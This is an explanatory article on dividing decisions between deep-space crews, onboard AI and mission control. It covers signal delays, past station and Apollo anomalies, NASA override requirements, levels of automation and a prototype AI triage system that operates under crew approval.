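# Human crews and artificial intelligence in deep-space settlement: shared decisions, conflicting goals and failures

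## What would people and AI be doing in a deep-space settlement, and when?

Deep-space settlement would mean people living for long periods, or permanently, on the Moon, on Mars or in large habitats far from Earth. Nobody has done it. Twelve astronauts walked on the Moon between 1969 and 1972, and none stayed longer than about three days. Every long stay in space since then has been in low Earth orbit, a few hundred kilometres up, where a crew can get home within a day.

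A habitat on another world has to keep its occupants alive at every hour of every day, and the few people inside cannot watch all of its systems. Mission control, the people on Earth who monitor and command a crewed mission, does much of the watching today, but it can help less as the distance grows and messages take longer to arrive. AI software would have to take over part of the job. Engineers, psychologists, philosophers and novelists have all worked on the questions of how much it should take over, on whose authority, and what happens when it goes wrong.

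An outpost is a base that depends on regular supply and replacement crews from Earth. Antarctic research stations are outposts in this sense, because although some house hundreds of people in summer, everybody eventually goes home. A settlement is a community in which people live indefinitely, whether or not it could survive without Earth. It might import medicines and computer chips for generations. NASA uses the word "outpost" in *Moon Base* (2026), its public description of the base it wants to build near the lunar south pole, and the plan fits the definition.

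### The work of staying alive

NASA's *Moon Base User's Guide* (2026) gives the most concrete list of what a base needs. It sets out "functional gaps", which are jobs that no existing hardware does well enough, if at all. For the first phase of the base, these include a pressurised habitat, at first for stays of days or weeks and then for a month or more, and ways to move water and gases into it from cargo carriers and to deal with waste. The power equipment should supply 5 kilowatts, about what two electric kettles draw, and be able to get through at least 120 hours of darkness. Crews and vehicles need a positioning and timing service because the Moon has no equivalent of GPS yet. Robots should be able to unload and handle 10-kilogram cargo, plug and unplug cables by remote control, and prepare building sites. On the medical side, NASA wants demonstrations of care over longer stays and of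 a crew operating independently of Earth.

Farming is much further off. Researchers are studying whether lunar soil could grow crops, but for now NASA lists food among the supplies that arrive by cargo ship. Repairs at this stage mean fitting spare parts sent from Earth. A settlement would need to make many of its own parts and grow at least some of its own food, and each would require a whole industry.

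Two entries on NASA's list apply directly to AI, though neither mentions it. The habitat must be able to run with nobody aboard between crewed missions, and automated machines that work near the crew must have safeguards. So the same software has to operate alone for months and then limit its actions around people once they arrive.

### From a pressure valve to human-level AI

People use the word "AI" for things that have little in common, and a habitat could contain all of them.

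Automation carries out a task by fixed rules. An example is a valve that shuts off a module when cabin pressure drops below a set value. Engineers can list every condition under which it will act and test each one.

A learned model gets its behaviour from data instead of from written rules. A model trained on years of sensor readings from water pumps might estimate that a particular pump has a 70% chance of failing within a month. A person or another system then has to act on that estimate. If the estimate is wrong, there may be no faulty line of code for an engineer to find.

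An AI agent chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal. If told to keep the water recycler running, an agent could read the pump estimate, check the stock of spares, take power from a greenhouse lamp, send a robot to swap the pump and rearrange the crew's morning around the work. Agents are useful because nobody has to write that sequence in advance, but this also causes many of the difficulties.

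Human-level AI remains hypothetical. In a habitat, it would do the mental work of the resident engineer, doctor and planner, including on problems nobody foresaw. If an unfamiliar mould began to clog the recycler, the AI would identify it, design an experiment to find what would kill it without poisoning the crew, and redesign the plumbing.

Real systems can combine agents, learned models and fixed rules. For example, an agent may use a learned model to choose an action, then carry it out through a valve that is still controlled by a fixed rule. "Onboard AI" means software, whether simple or sophisticated, that runs inside the spacecraft or habitat and can work without a link to Earth.

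NASA's near-term expectations for AI are among the more modest. Kevin Murphy, the agency's acting chief AI officer, told TechTarget for *GenAI's role in a return trek to the moon and beyond* that the Artemis lunar programme now uses generative AI for tasks such as searching technical documents and telemetry. He expected AI to help a future base predict maintenance needs, allocate resources, choose which scientific data to send home and adjust schedules. He also said that humans keep the final say and that AI "cannot be held responsible for safety".

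*Space AI* (Wang, 2025), a survey, gives "AI for Multi-Planetary Life" its own category, covering habitat construction, the use of local resources, life support and ecological management. The survey is best read as a description of what people hope to build, because no habitat exists beyond Earth orbit in which to try any of it, and Wang lists the verification of autonomous decisions among the open problems.

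### The plans as they stand in December 2026

In April 2026 the American programme sent four astronauts around the Moon and back on Artemis II, the first crew to make the trip since 1972. *Történelmi évet zárt az űripar* (2026), in the Hungarian business daily Világgazdaság, notes that they passed Apollo 13's distance record, at more than 400,000 kilometres from Earth.

NASA had planned for Artemis III to land astronauts on the Moon in 2027. Artemis III will now stay in Earth orbit and practise docking with the commercial landers, and Artemis IV will attempt the landing in 2028, according to Discover Magazine's *Major Changes to NASA's Artemis III and Artemis IV Missions*. The date of Artemis III has also changed. In February, NASA's administrator, Jared Isaacman, hoped for mid-2027, and in April he said late 2027, according to Space.com's *Artemis 3 has been pushed to late 2027*. By 23 October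 he was speaking of the summer again, according to *NASA adopting Apollo's urgency to build a moon base*, an Associated Press report carried by Boston 25 News.

Whether the 2028 Moon landing happens on time depends mostly on SpaceX and Blue Origin, which are building rival landers and have only about two years to prove them. According to CBS News, in *NASA says Artemis program adjustments improve shot at 2028 moon landing*, they must still demonstrate rapid launches of very large rockets, large-scale refuelling in orbit, and an uncrewed Moon landing before any crew rides down. NASA's inspector general estimates that one SpaceX landing will need 10 to 20 tanker flights, as Spaceflight Now reports in *NASA inspector general assesses agency's management of moon lander risk*. Nobody has ever attempted refuelling on that scale. By late October, only one of SpaceX's Starship test flights had reached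 orbit. Blue Origin lost a New Glenn rocket in a launch-pad explosion in May, and Világgazdaság gives January 2027 as the earliest date for the next New Glenn launch.

The inspector general also found that NASA has no means of rescuing a crew stranded in space or on the lunar surface. The maximum accepted risk of losing a crew on the first landings is about 1 in 30 from launch to splashdown. Both facts would matter to a crew deciding how far to trust the software that runs its vehicle.

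Beyond the landings, NASA announced the Moon Base in March 2026 and divided it into three phases.

| Phase | Dates | Launches | Landings | Payload to the surface | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | to 2029 | 25 | 21 | about 4 tonnes | first crewed base mission |
| Two | 2029–2032 | 27 | 24 | about 60 tonnes | two crewed missions a year |
| Three | 2032 onwards | 29 | 28 | about 150 tonnes | continuous presence |

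The payloads total about 214 tonnes, roughly half the mass of the International Space Station. That would support what Isaacman calls a small scientific outpost that "may one day resemble a city", though he gave no date for the city. In a notice for an event on 8 December, NASA still refers to a sustainable lunar presence by the end of the decade, but the phases of its plan put continuous occupation after 2032.

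The early schedule has already slipped. In May NASA was aiming to fly the first three Moon Base missions by the end of 2026, FOX 35 Orlando reported in *Life on the moon*. The first was to use a Blue Origin lander in the autumn, but the grounding of the New Glenn rocket has delayed it until 2027 at the earliest. In October NASA still expected another company, Astrobotic, to launch its lander by the end of the year.

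Congress funds NASA one year at a time, so money for the later stages of these plans is not guaranteed. NASA's announced contracts for the base so far cover landers, rovers and survey drones. Congress has not yet appropriated money for the permanent habitats of the 2030s. Artemis received $7.8 billion in fiscal year 2026, and the White House wants $8.5 billion for 2027. Congress had not passed that budget by late November. *White House Requests Billions for NASA, Golden Dome in Next CR* (Smith, 2026) reports that the administration then asked for an extra $2 billion in the next stopgap law and warned of delays without it.

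Congress does not look hostile, since Senate appropriators have proposed $24.9 billion for NASA as a whole, compared with the $18.8 billion the administration requested, according to Smith (2026) in *Senate Appropriations CJS Subcommittee Proposes $24.9 Billion for NASA in FY2027*. But The Planetary Society, in *The Space Advocate Newsletter, November 2026* (2026), expects the new Congress to make the final decision, and Isaacman has not yet persuaded its Democratic majority to support the Moon Base.

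China aims to land astronauts on the Moon by 2030 and has been testing the rocket, capsule and lander for the flight. Its plans for a lunar base are less firm. In 2021, China and Russia published a roadmap for an International Lunar Research Station, with construction between 2026 and 2035 and full use from 2036. Robots would run the station at first, and people would follow later.

SpaceX has the largest ambitions, but its dates are the least binding. The company has long said its purpose is to build a self-sufficient city on Mars. In 2017 its founder, Elon Musk, aimed to land the first people there in 2024, but that year passed without even a cargo flight. In February 2026 he said that SpaceX had shifted its focus to building a city on the Moon first. He thought this could be done in under ten years, while a city on Mars would take more than twenty. NASA's contract pays for a lunar lander,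 not a city. SpaceX raised $75 billion when it sold shares to the public in June, but much of its near-term business is close to Earth. In November, for example, American regulators allowed it to launch up to a million data-processing satellites. Casey Dreier, The Planetary Society's chief of space policy, calls SpaceX "functionally an AI company" and warns that relying on a single commercial provider exposes NASA to that provider's business cycle.

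NASA's current Mars projects prepare for crews but do not send any. The agency plans a nuclear-electric propulsion demonstrator and a set of robotic helicopters that would scout landing regions. As of December 2026, no settlement is funded. The plans for the Moon and Mars have so far produced one crewed flight around the Moon, hardware in production for two more Artemis missions, the beginnings of a robotic programme at the lunar south pole, and many announcements.

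### What the AI might be like by then

AI forecasts vary far more than the mission schedules do. Two illustrative dates, not predictions, show what that means for a settlement. AI that outperforms most professionals at desk work arrives in 2030 in the fast case and in 2050 in the slow case.

A single date can suggest too much certainty. A forecaster may give such AI an even chance of arriving by 2050, assuming it arrives this century. If the forecaster doubts that assumption, the overall chance of arrival by 2050 is less than even. A settlement also needs a lot of physical work, such as mending pipes, laying foundations and tending plants, and an AI could outdo most professionals at desk work without being able to do any of it.

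The fast case assumes that AI progress compounds steadily. Suppose the length of task an AI system can complete, measured by the time a skilled person would need, doubled every four months. It would grow eightfold each year and more than thirty-thousandfold in five years, from a day's work to more than a century's. Few trends continue at that rate for so long, but it would also be unrealistic to plan for 2080 as if progress were about to stop.

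The fast and slow cases differ mainly in the AI that the early bases would have. In the fast case, software would match human specialists at desk work before the first continuous crew moves into the Moon Base. In the slow case, the base would probably be in its second decade when software reached that level. The difference hardly matters for a large settlement in 2100, which would have AI very different from today's in either case.

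The AI inside an early base may also trail the best AI on Earth by some years. Builders have to finalise and test flight equipment long before launch, and Murphy says NASA favours efficient, trusted systems over the largest model available. Electricity is also limited, as a common eight-processor data-centre server can draw about 10 kilowatts, twice the power target for the Moon Base's first phase. Until that changes, the most capable models would have to advise from Earth while smaller ones run on board.

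Present evidence, which comes from spacecraft, simulated missions and today's language models, is therefore a fair guide to the outposts of the 2030s and perhaps the 2040s, but a poor guide to what AI could do in a city on Mars at the end of the century. Some constraints will be the same in 2100. Radio signals will travel no faster, people will still need oxygen, and anyone who delegates a task will still have to check whether it is being done as intended.

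Every later question involves the crew, the onboard AI and the people on Earth, none of which is really a single actor. The crew may be four astronauts under orders or, in a settlement, several thousand residents with children. The onboard AI may be a dozen products, each from a different supplier, since NASA intends to build its base from systems supplied by many companies and several countries. The people on Earth include the flight controllers, the agency that employs them, the firms that wrote the software and can update it, and the legislators who decide each year whether the next supply ship flies.

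## Why can mission control not keep making every decision?

Flight controllers on Earth send most of the commands to the International Space Station, watch its sensor readings and talk the crew through complicated jobs. *The Impact of Delayed Communication on NASA's Human-Systems Operations*, a 2024 literature review by Parisi, McTigue and colleagues, reports that 15 to 20 specialists sit in the main control room in Houston. Counting the back rooms and the engineers who investigate faults, more than 80 people are on hand during the day. Vera (2025), in *From Space to Street*, estimates that the flight controllers have about 660 years of console experience between them.

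Astronauts on the station usually have no access to the data controllers monitor, according to Buckland, Parisi and colleagues in *NASA'S Identified Risk of Adverse Outcomes Due to Inadequate Human-Systems Integration Architecture*. They often stop in the middle of a repair and wait for controllers on Earth to approve the next step. Controllers run some procedures with no input from the crew, and they may change a setting to test a theory about a fault without the astronauts knowing.

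The arrangement works well close to Earth, partly because cargo ships can bring spare parts and a crew can be home within hours. No ship could resupply a crew on the way to Mars, and Vera notes that after the first three or four weeks of flight, the crew would need about a year to get back.

### Seconds at the Moon, minutes at Mars

A radio signal takes 1.3 seconds to reach the Moon and up to 22 minutes to reach Mars, according to Wu and Vera (2019) in *Supporting Crew Autonomy in Deep Space Exploration*. When Mars is at its closest, the signal takes about 3 minutes. Even if mission control answered immediately, a crew at Mars would wait about 6 to 44 minutes for a reply, depending on the positions of the planets.

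At the Moon, the communication delay will be longer than the speed of light requires. Apollo crews waited about 3 seconds for an answer. *Effects of Communication Delay on Human Spaceflight Missions* (Parisi, Panontin and colleagues, 2023) estimates that Artemis crews will wait 5 to 14 seconds, because NASA's Deep Space Network, which carries the signals, now adds more delay.

About every 26 months, the Sun comes between Earth and Mars and blocks all messages for nearly two weeks. A relay satellite well to one side of the Sun could carry messages around it, but each would still take more than 20 minutes to arrive.

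To see how these delays would affect a mission, Parisi and colleagues reviewed anomalies from Apollo and the space station. An anomaly is any unexpected behaviour of the vehicle, habitat or crew's equipment. They asked at what delay Earth's help would have come too late, and drew up a scale of the jobs that would have to move on board.

| Round-trip delay | What the crew must take over | Example |
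|---|---|---|
| Near zero | Very little, since Earth commands the vehicle | The space station today |
| About 3 seconds | Piloting | Apollo 11's manual landing |
| 5–10 seconds | Complex tasks without live supervision | Assembly work on a spacewalk |
| 1–5 minutes | Some time-critical decisions | Restarting a vital system that has shut down |
| About 10 minutes | All minute-to-minute running of the vehicle | Tracing a dangerous fault of unknown origin |

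Everything beyond 3 seconds is described as "notional" because no mission data exist for longer delays. The exact boundaries are informed guesses, but the order of the rows is convincing, since a job that needs an answer within seconds must move away from mission control before one that can wait for minutes.

Even a delay of seconds at the Moon can make a warning from mission control arrive too late. On Apollo 16, mission control noticed loose straps on one astronaut's tool harness at the end of a moonwalk and told his companion to fasten them before they snagged. Had the round-trip delay been 12 seconds, the warning could have arrived after a strap had caught. The snag would not have been fatal, and the researchers acknowledge that such incidents look minor one at a time. They suspect that many of them would add up over a long stay, but nobody has measured by how much.

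In a much more serious case, an oxygen tank exploded on Apollo 13 in April 1970 on the way to the Moon, and the main spacecraft began to lose power. Mission control believed that one fuel cell had only 18 minutes left. In that time the crew had to start up the lunar lander, their lifeboat, and save the navigation data from the main ship's computer. The normal transfer procedure took about 20 minutes, so controllers shortened it while the crew were already at work, telling them which steps to leave out. One astronaut read the steps back for confirmation while another asked how he would know if the fuel cell was failing.

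In the short excerpt of the conversation that Parisi and colleagues reproduce, the crew asked for an answer or a confirmation five times. At 14 seconds each, waiting would have used up 70 seconds of the 18 minutes, and the excerpt is only a small part of the exchange. Preparation also helped. NASA's *The International Space Station* (2018), a book by its flight directors, credits earlier training exercises with getting the team to think about using the lander as a lifeboat. But the team still had to talk with the crew to turn the idea into a list of switches that would work that night.

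### The cooling failure of December 2013

On 11 December 2013, automatic controls shut down a pump on the outside of the space station after detecting that the ammonia it circulated was too cold. The pump served one of the two loops that carry heat away from the station's equipment. The second loop could not carry all the heat alone, so some critical equipment was in danger of overheating if the first stayed off.

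About 30 alarms sounded in the first half hour. One flight controller immediately began restarting the pump, while others worked out which equipment they could switch off or move to the remaining loop. The crew carried on with their planned day. The pump restarted, but half an hour into the incident the loop was still too cold, even though controllers had commanded a valve to send all the fluid around the cooler. Engineers suspected the valve and began to search old records and manufacturing data that existed only on Earth. In the evening, the crew helped power down equipment.

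One of the station's connecting modules could not run on the second loop alone, according to NASA's *ISS Daily Summary Report* (2013). *NASA ISS On-Orbit Status 12 December 2013* (Boucher, 2013) records that by the next day controllers had switched off half the electrical load in that module and in the European and Japanese laboratories. They had also moved the suspect valve through its entire range overnight, but still could not control the temperature properly.

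NASA said it had no concern for the crew's safety, collectSPACE reported. Even so, four shifts of operators and engineers worked on the problem around the clock for 12 days. Astronauts replaced the pump in two spacewalks, on 21 and 24 December. Engineers then reactivated the loop and began restarting the idle experiments (Clark, 2013, *Space station coolant loop reactivated after spacewalks*).

Parisi and colleagues imagined the first two hours of this failure on a ship bound for Mars, with four people aboard and Earth 20 minutes away by radio. The crew would have to make sense of the alarms and start on the pump at once. That job needs two people, one to carry out the steps and one to check them, as in mission control. The other two would decide what to switch off. When the loop stayed cold, somebody would also have to test the valve, and somebody would have to keep Earth informed.

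Earth would hear of the fault after 20 minutes. Parisi and colleagues allow the specialists there 15 minutes to work on it and another 20 for their reply to reach the ship, by which time their advice would rest on data 55 minutes old. The specialists would probably not risk sending commands directly to the ship, because they could not know its current state. They would still be the best people to work out, over the following days, why the valve had failed. The crew could then repair the loop only if the ship carried a spare pump.

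This is a projection, and nobody would copy the station's cooling system exactly for a Mars ship. A ship with two full-sized loops, either of which could carry all the heat, would give its crew far more time. The task count is still instructive because four people would have to do, within minutes, work that a whole control room did in 2013, and they would need data that today's crews do not see.

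### When Earth can still decide

Flight controllers think about faults in terms of time to effect, the time between a fault and the harm it causes if nobody acts. It gives a simple test of whether Earth can make a decision. The sensor data must travel to Earth, specialists must work out what is wrong, their instructions must travel back, and the crew must carry them out. Earth can therefore decide only if

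time to effect > round-trip delay + diagnosis time + repair time.

The formula holds only if one exchange is enough. If the specialists need to try something and see the result, each attempt adds another round trip. At a round-trip delay of 40 minutes, testing a faulty valve 20 times would take more than 13 hours in signal travel alone. During the two-week blackout, the delay is effectively the time left until contact resumes.

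If the carbon dioxide remover broke in a 300-cubic-metre cabin, about the volume of a small house, a crew of six would raise the carbon dioxide level to 1% in about 21 hours. This assumes that each person breathes out about 1 kilogram of carbon dioxide a day and that fans keep the air mixed. One per cent of the cabin is 3 cubic metres, which would hold about 5.5 kilograms of carbon dioxide at normal pressure and room temperature. Ordinary air already contains a little, so the crew would need to add about 5.3 kilograms, at a rate of 6 kilograms a day.

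At that level some people would have headaches and might think less clearly, though concentrations would have to be several times higher to threaten life. Suppose diagnosis takes six hours and the repair another six. Even with Mars at its farthest, one exchange with Earth brings the total to less than 13 hours, which leaves time for about eleven more exchanges. If the air was already stale, at 0.3%, it would reach 1% in about 15 hours, leaving time for only three more.

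The crew has far less time in a fire. If smoke made a compartment unbreathable in five minutes, Earth's first reply would come too late, because it takes six minutes to arrive even when Mars is closest.

A fast leak is nearly as bad. Air would rush out of a hole 5 centimetres across at close to the speed of sound, and the pressure in the same 300-cubic-metre cabin would fall by half in roughly ten minutes, like going suddenly from sea level to an altitude of 5,500 metres. With Mars at its farthest, the alarm would take 22 minutes to reach Earth, and by then less than a quarter of the air would be left. At the Moon, mission control could offer advice during either emergency, but the crew would have to act before it arrived.

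Crews already respond to fires and leaks without waiting for permission because they train for them, as the station's crew did in 2015 when an alarm wrongly indicated an ammonia leak. They can refer slow problems to Earth. Wu and Vera worry most about the faults in between, for which crews have no rehearsed response and may not have time to consult Earth. The cooling failure was one of these. In the first half hour, nobody knew how long the equipment would last because nobody knew what was wrong with the cooling loop. A crew needs a rough diagnosis before it can judge whether it has time to ask Earth for help.

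Safing is a pre-approved automatic action that puts equipment into a safe state. Panontin, Parisi and colleagues (2021) warn in *Human-Systems Integration Needs Analysis for On-board Anomaly Resolution During Earth Independent Operations* that safing will not always be enough, or even possible, while a ship waits for mission control. The pump's automatic shutdown in 2013 was a protective action that dealt with the cold fluid but, by stopping the flow, created a risk of overheating elsewhere.

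Designers can also lengthen the time to effect. Doubling the cabin's volume doubles the time before carbon dioxide reaches 1%, and a second remover that shares no parts with the first may prevent the emergency. This is probably the cheapest way to give mission control time to help. But Valinia, Folta and colleagues (2023), in *Risk trade-space analysis for safe human expeditions to Mars*, point out that better testing and added robustness address only foreseen failures.

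The remaining option is to give the crew as much of mission control's capability as will fit on board. In 2019, Wu and Vera expected that only some of it could move on board, and they rejected a "mission control in a box" that would leave the crew with little to do. They considered people far better at unfamiliar problems than any current or foreseeable technology, but their judgment about foreseeable technology has held up poorly. In 2025 Vera made the more modest claim that people and AI succeed and fail in different ways. He would let onboard systems automate as much as they safely can, rely on the crew to solve problems flexibly, and leave everything that is not urgent to Earth.

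### How often would a crew need an answer at once?

NASA tracks about 30 risks to the people on its missions. One is that a crew with less help from Earth will be unable to handle an unexpected malfunction or carry out a critical procedure. NASA long called this the risk of inadequate "human-systems integration architecture", its term for the arrangement of crew, machines, experts and data that keeps a mission going, but has since renamed it after "Earth-independent" operations. Buckland and colleagues describe it as the risk that the crew "will not be able to keep the vehicle alive". NASA rates it red, its highest level, for Mars missions and for lunar missions longer than 30 days.

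The rating rests partly on an estimate that an urgent, safety-critical anomaly is more than 10% likely even on a mission of under 30 days. The estimate draws on 2021 work by Panontin and colleagues, who analysed malfunctions on Apollo and the station, listened in remotely as engineers investigated faults, read flight logs, and interviewed astronauts and controllers. The station had 67 high-priority anomalies between 2001 and 2019. Valinia and colleagues count 33 of these, or 1.7 a year, as vehicle failures that needed urgent diagnosis. Panontin and colleagues attribute 35 of the 67 to vehicle malfunctions, but the difference is too small to affect the argument.

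If such anomalies occur at random at the station's rate of 1.7 a year, the chance of at least one in 30 days is about 13%, which is enough to account for the 10% figure. Apollo's record was much worse. On 10 of its 11 crewed missions, all shorter than two weeks, the crew had a significant anomaly and relied heavily on mission control to deal with it.

At the station's average rate, a crew on a three-year Mars mission would face about five urgent anomalies. That estimate may be too low, because the station had three to four a year in its first six years, and a Mars ship would also be new on its first voyage. At the early rate, the crew would face about ten. Valinia and colleagues find that a faster trip of about 400 days would cut the number of failures by a factor of two or three, but the crew would still face the same communication delays.

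These numbers may not carry over directly to a Mars mission, because the station is far larger than any planned Mars ship and astronauts were still assembling it during its worst years. An anomaly can also need urgent diagnosis without being one that would kill a crew left to itself. The cooling failure counts as urgent, for example, but NASA never thought the astronauts were in danger. Although the 10% figure appears in several papers, an overlapping group of researchers produced them from the same records, so the repetition adds little support. The records indicate that a Mars crew will very likely face at least one serious surprise, but they can't be used to estimate the chance that the crew would fail to cope with it.

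### What the delay experiments have tested

Researchers have tested communication delays on people, mostly in analog missions, which simulate spaceflight with an isolated crew on Earth. In NASA's NEEMO missions, for example, crews lived in an undersea habitat off Florida and worked with a control room on the surface. Parisi and colleagues list analog trials with round-trip delays from almost nothing to 40 minutes. The crews did routine work and simulated spacewalks, and in some trials dealt with medical emergencies or equipment faults. In a 2013 experiment, astronauts on the space station also worked with a delay of about 100 seconds.

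Communication between crew and ground worsened as the delay grew. In fast-moving situations, the two sides soon had different ideas of what was happening. Earlier research suggests that delay also weakens the sense of being one team. But the groups studied were small, the experimenters did not all measure the same things, and some of the tasks were much easier than a real emergency. Kintz and colleagues warned in 2016 that unrealistic trials may underestimate the effect of delay, especially on complex or dangerous work.

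The 2024 review by Parisi and colleagues found large gaps in research on communication delays. Of the 117 papers they collected, 22 reported an experiment in which two groups or individuals had to work together across a delay. These 22 papers gave 32 results. Twenty-eight concerned delays like those on a Mars mission, three concerned one-way delays of under two seconds, and only one concerned a delay in the range that Artemis crews will experience.

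That one result came from air traffic controllers rather than a space experiment. They gave instructions to people playing drone pilots and found a delay of five seconds each way less acceptable than a delay of one second. The review takes this as an early sign that Artemis delays could be noticeably harder to work with than Apollo's. The evidence is thin, since directing drones has little in common with repairing a habitat and the controllers only rated how acceptable the delay was.

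Four of the 22 papers studied problem-solving with a Mars-like delay, and all four used five minutes each way. No paper that met the review's criteria tested problem-solving at 22 minutes, when the crew would have to take the lead.

The paper's survey of 92 analog missions found only one, Mars-500, with any communication delay in the lunar range. In this simulated Mars flight, which began in 2010, the delay varied from 8 seconds to more than 12 minutes. Nobody has published findings on the part with the shortest delays.

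Delays of only a few seconds could also cause trouble, because people still try to hold a normal conversation, which nobody does when the delay is several minutes. *Enabling effective communication for human space exploration beyond Low Earth Orbit*, a study for the European Space Agency, suggests that they then interrupt each other and answer the wrong remark, though this is still a hypothesis. The study also found that therapy, unlike Apollo 13's startup procedure, can tolerate a longer wait. A therapist on the ground could deliver psychological therapy to a crew member across a delay of five minutes each way, using a messaging method called Space Braiding.

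Parisi and colleagues have designed a laboratory test to fill the gap in research on lunar communication delays. One participant plays an astronaut and another plays mission control, and they work together over video calls with delays from zero to ten seconds. NASA also planned to use lunar delays in two series of missions at HERA, its simulated habitat in Houston. These trials could show how much supervision Earth can still give a crew on the Moon. They will not test how four tired people handle a fault nobody has seen before when they must wait 44 minutes for each answer.

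## How can decisions be divided between the crew, the onboard AI and Earth?

Four astronauts cannot do all the work of a control room, so software on a distant ship would have to make some of the decisions that flight controllers make today. Engineers have long argued about how many decisions to give a computer. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan and William Verplank of MIT studied the control of undersea robots, where signals between operator and machine can also be slow. They drew up a scale of ten levels of automation that engineers still use. The table gives a simplified version.

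| Level | What the computer does |
|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help, so the person decides and acts |
| 2 | Lists all the options |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few |
| 4 | Recommends one option |
| 5 | Carries out its recommendation if the person approves |
| 6 | Allows the person a limited time to veto, then acts |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the person |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the person only if the person asks |
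| 9 | Acts, and informs the person only if it calculates that it should |
| 10 | Decides and acts alone, ignoring the person |

Signal delay can put the same decision at different levels of the scale for the crew and for Earth. Suppose the onboard AI plans to switch to a spare pump and allows ten minutes for a veto. This is level 6 for the crew but level 7 for mission control if the round-trip delay is 40 minutes, because the message announcing the plan reaches Earth ten minutes after the switch. To give Earth a veto, the AI would have to wait 40 minutes plus the time the controllers needed to decide.

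### Different levels for different parts of a job

In *A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (2000), Raja Parasuraman, Sheridan and Christopher Wickens divided a system's work into four functions: gathering information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. Each function can have its own level of automation, so a single level rarely describes the whole system.

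Suppose an astronaut has chest pain. A monitor records her heartbeat automatically, and software compares the trace with thousands of others and identifies a probable rhythm disorder. The software then suggests two drugs, and the crew's medical officer chooses one and injects it by hand. Recording and analysis are almost fully automatic, the choice of drug is at level 3, and the injection is at level 1. A rover can have the opposite arrangement, with a geologist choosing where to go and the software doing all the driving.

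Parasuraman and his co-authors wanted designers to choose each level of automation first by its effect on people, including their workload and their understanding of the situation, and then by the machine's reliability and the consequences of a mistake. They were comfortable with a lot of automation in gathering and analysing information. They generally preferred the computer to advise on risky decisions rather than make them, except when a person would have no time to respond, as when a nuclear reactor drops its control rods automatically.

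Analysing and deciding are harder to separate than they appear in the model. If the software shows the medical officer one diagnosis and leaves out two others that fit the trace, it has largely determined her decision, even though she still makes the final choice. An astronaut's right to approve an action gives her little control if she cannot look at the evidence for it.

### NASA's rules on control and override

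Human rating is NASA's process for certifying that a vehicle is safe enough to carry people. NASA's *Crewed Deep Space Systems Human Rating Certification Requirements and Standards* (2021) covers crewed landers and surface bases, but leaves further requirements for Mars until planning is more advanced.

The first relevant rule requires a vehicle to allow "autonomous operation of system and subsystem functions" whose loss "would result in a catastrophic event". Here "autonomous" means independent of Earth, but not necessarily of people, so an astronaut turning a valve by hand could satisfy the rule. But the crew might be ill, unconscious or outside. In its guidance on the same rule in another standard, *HR-39*, a page of NASA's software handbook, says the vehicle must then be able to put itself into a safe state without help from the crew or the ground.

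Other rules give the crew control. The crew must be able to "monitor, operate, and control the crewed deep space system and subsystems" wherever this is necessary for the mission or would prevent a catastrophe or an abort. They must also be able to control the spacecraft's flight path and attitude manually, and to override higher-level software or automation, such as an automatic abort or change of mode. The override requirement applies only when switching to manual control "will not cause a catastrophic event".

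People elsewhere, usually in mission control, must have remote control under the same three conditions. NASA does not require unbroken radio contact for this.

The same document also requires the vehicle to survive at least one accidental wrong command from an astronaut or a controller on Earth, even if another part has already failed. The vehicle must also be able to limit the damage from hazardous behaviour by critical software, because NASA accepts that proving complex software free of such behaviour is very difficult.

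These rules describe what the equipment must make possible, but they don't establish which command should take priority if an astronaut and a flight controller send opposite ones. The override rule also leaves much to judgment, since NASA's managers and safety authorities must decide during design which transitions would be too dangerous.

### A false alarm on the way to Mars

On 14 January 2015 an alarm on the International Space Station indicated that toxic ammonia might be leaking into the cabin through a heat exchanger, which passes heat from the water loop inside the station to the ammonia loop outside. Software shut down ventilation, and the crew retreated to the Russian part of the station. Controllers looked for other signs of a leak and found none. They traced the alarm to a faulty reading from a computer that relays data, and restarted the computer. The alarm cleared, and air measurements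 showed no ammonia.

*Toward Evidence-Driven Human-Agent-Robot Teaming for Earth-Independent Anomaly Triage* (Lopez-Francos, Shalal and Gallagher, 2026) describes how a crew might handle a similar alarm on the way to Mars. At the start, pre-approved logic isolates the ventilation without waiting for the AI, while an AI agent tells the crew to move to a safe area and confirm that everyone is clear.

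The agent then asks whether anyone noticed irritation, haze, droplets or an unusual noise before leaving. It stores their exact words alongside its interpretation. A separate diagnostic program ranks three explanations: a real leak, a false reading, and another fault in the cooling system. If nobody noticed anything, a leak becomes less likely, but the module stays closed because wrongly ruling one out could kill someone.

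Next, a small flying robot already inside the closed module inspects the heat exchanger with a camera, a thermal imager and an ammonia sensor. Its instructions include a time limit and conditions for stopping. The robot finds no ammonia, and other checks show that the data-relay computer is in an inconsistent state. The agent now ranks a false reading first among the possible explanations and tells the crew which observations changed the ranking.

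After the crew approve, a fixed program restarts the computer and the alarm clears. The agent still may not declare the module safe, because that requires a separate measurement of the cabin air and confirmation by the crew.

Some invented numbers show why the last check is worthwhile. Suppose a leak and a false alarm are equally likely at first, and that the crew would notice nothing in 20% of real leaks and 95% of false alarms. Once they report nothing unusual, the chance of a leak falls from 50% to about 17%. Suppose the robot would also miss 10% of real leaks, and correctly find clean air in 99% of false alarms. If it finds clean air, the chance falls to about 2%. That is still too high for a crew about to take off their masks. The true figure might be higher, since the robot is more likely to miss a leak that is too small for the crew to notice.

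Lopez-Francos and colleagues divide all the system's actions into those that gather information and those that change the vehicle or commit the crew to a serious response. The AI agent can propose information-gathering actions from a fixed list, such as asking a question or sending the robot to take a picture. A separate program checks each request against the safety rules and gets the crew's confirmation where the rules require it. Actions in the second group need the crew's approval unless they are pre-approved steps to put the vehicle in a safe state, and a fixed program carries them out instead of the agent. The agent also cannot edit the official record of the vehicle's state or set the confidence level of the diagnosis.

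The rules are different when a base is empty. In the second example, a power connector on the Moon starts to overheat because it is only partly plugged in and has dust in it. A crew on site could cut off that part of the network, reroute the power, approve a robotic repair or fix the connector themselves. If nobody is there, the system may take only reversible steps that people have authorised in advance, and if those don't work, the connector stays disconnected. When there is a link, Earth can review the record and advise, but neither example depends on a prompt reply.

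The researchers built a prototype for the ammonia case. The AI models ran on a desktop computer, a talking tabletop robot stood in for the crew's interface, and a wheeled robot drove to a mock equipment rack. They simulated the ammonia reading. The sequence ran from start to finish, which shows that the parts can work together. The researchers did not measure whether the system helps people reach the right diagnosis more often or faster, and they don't claim that it does.

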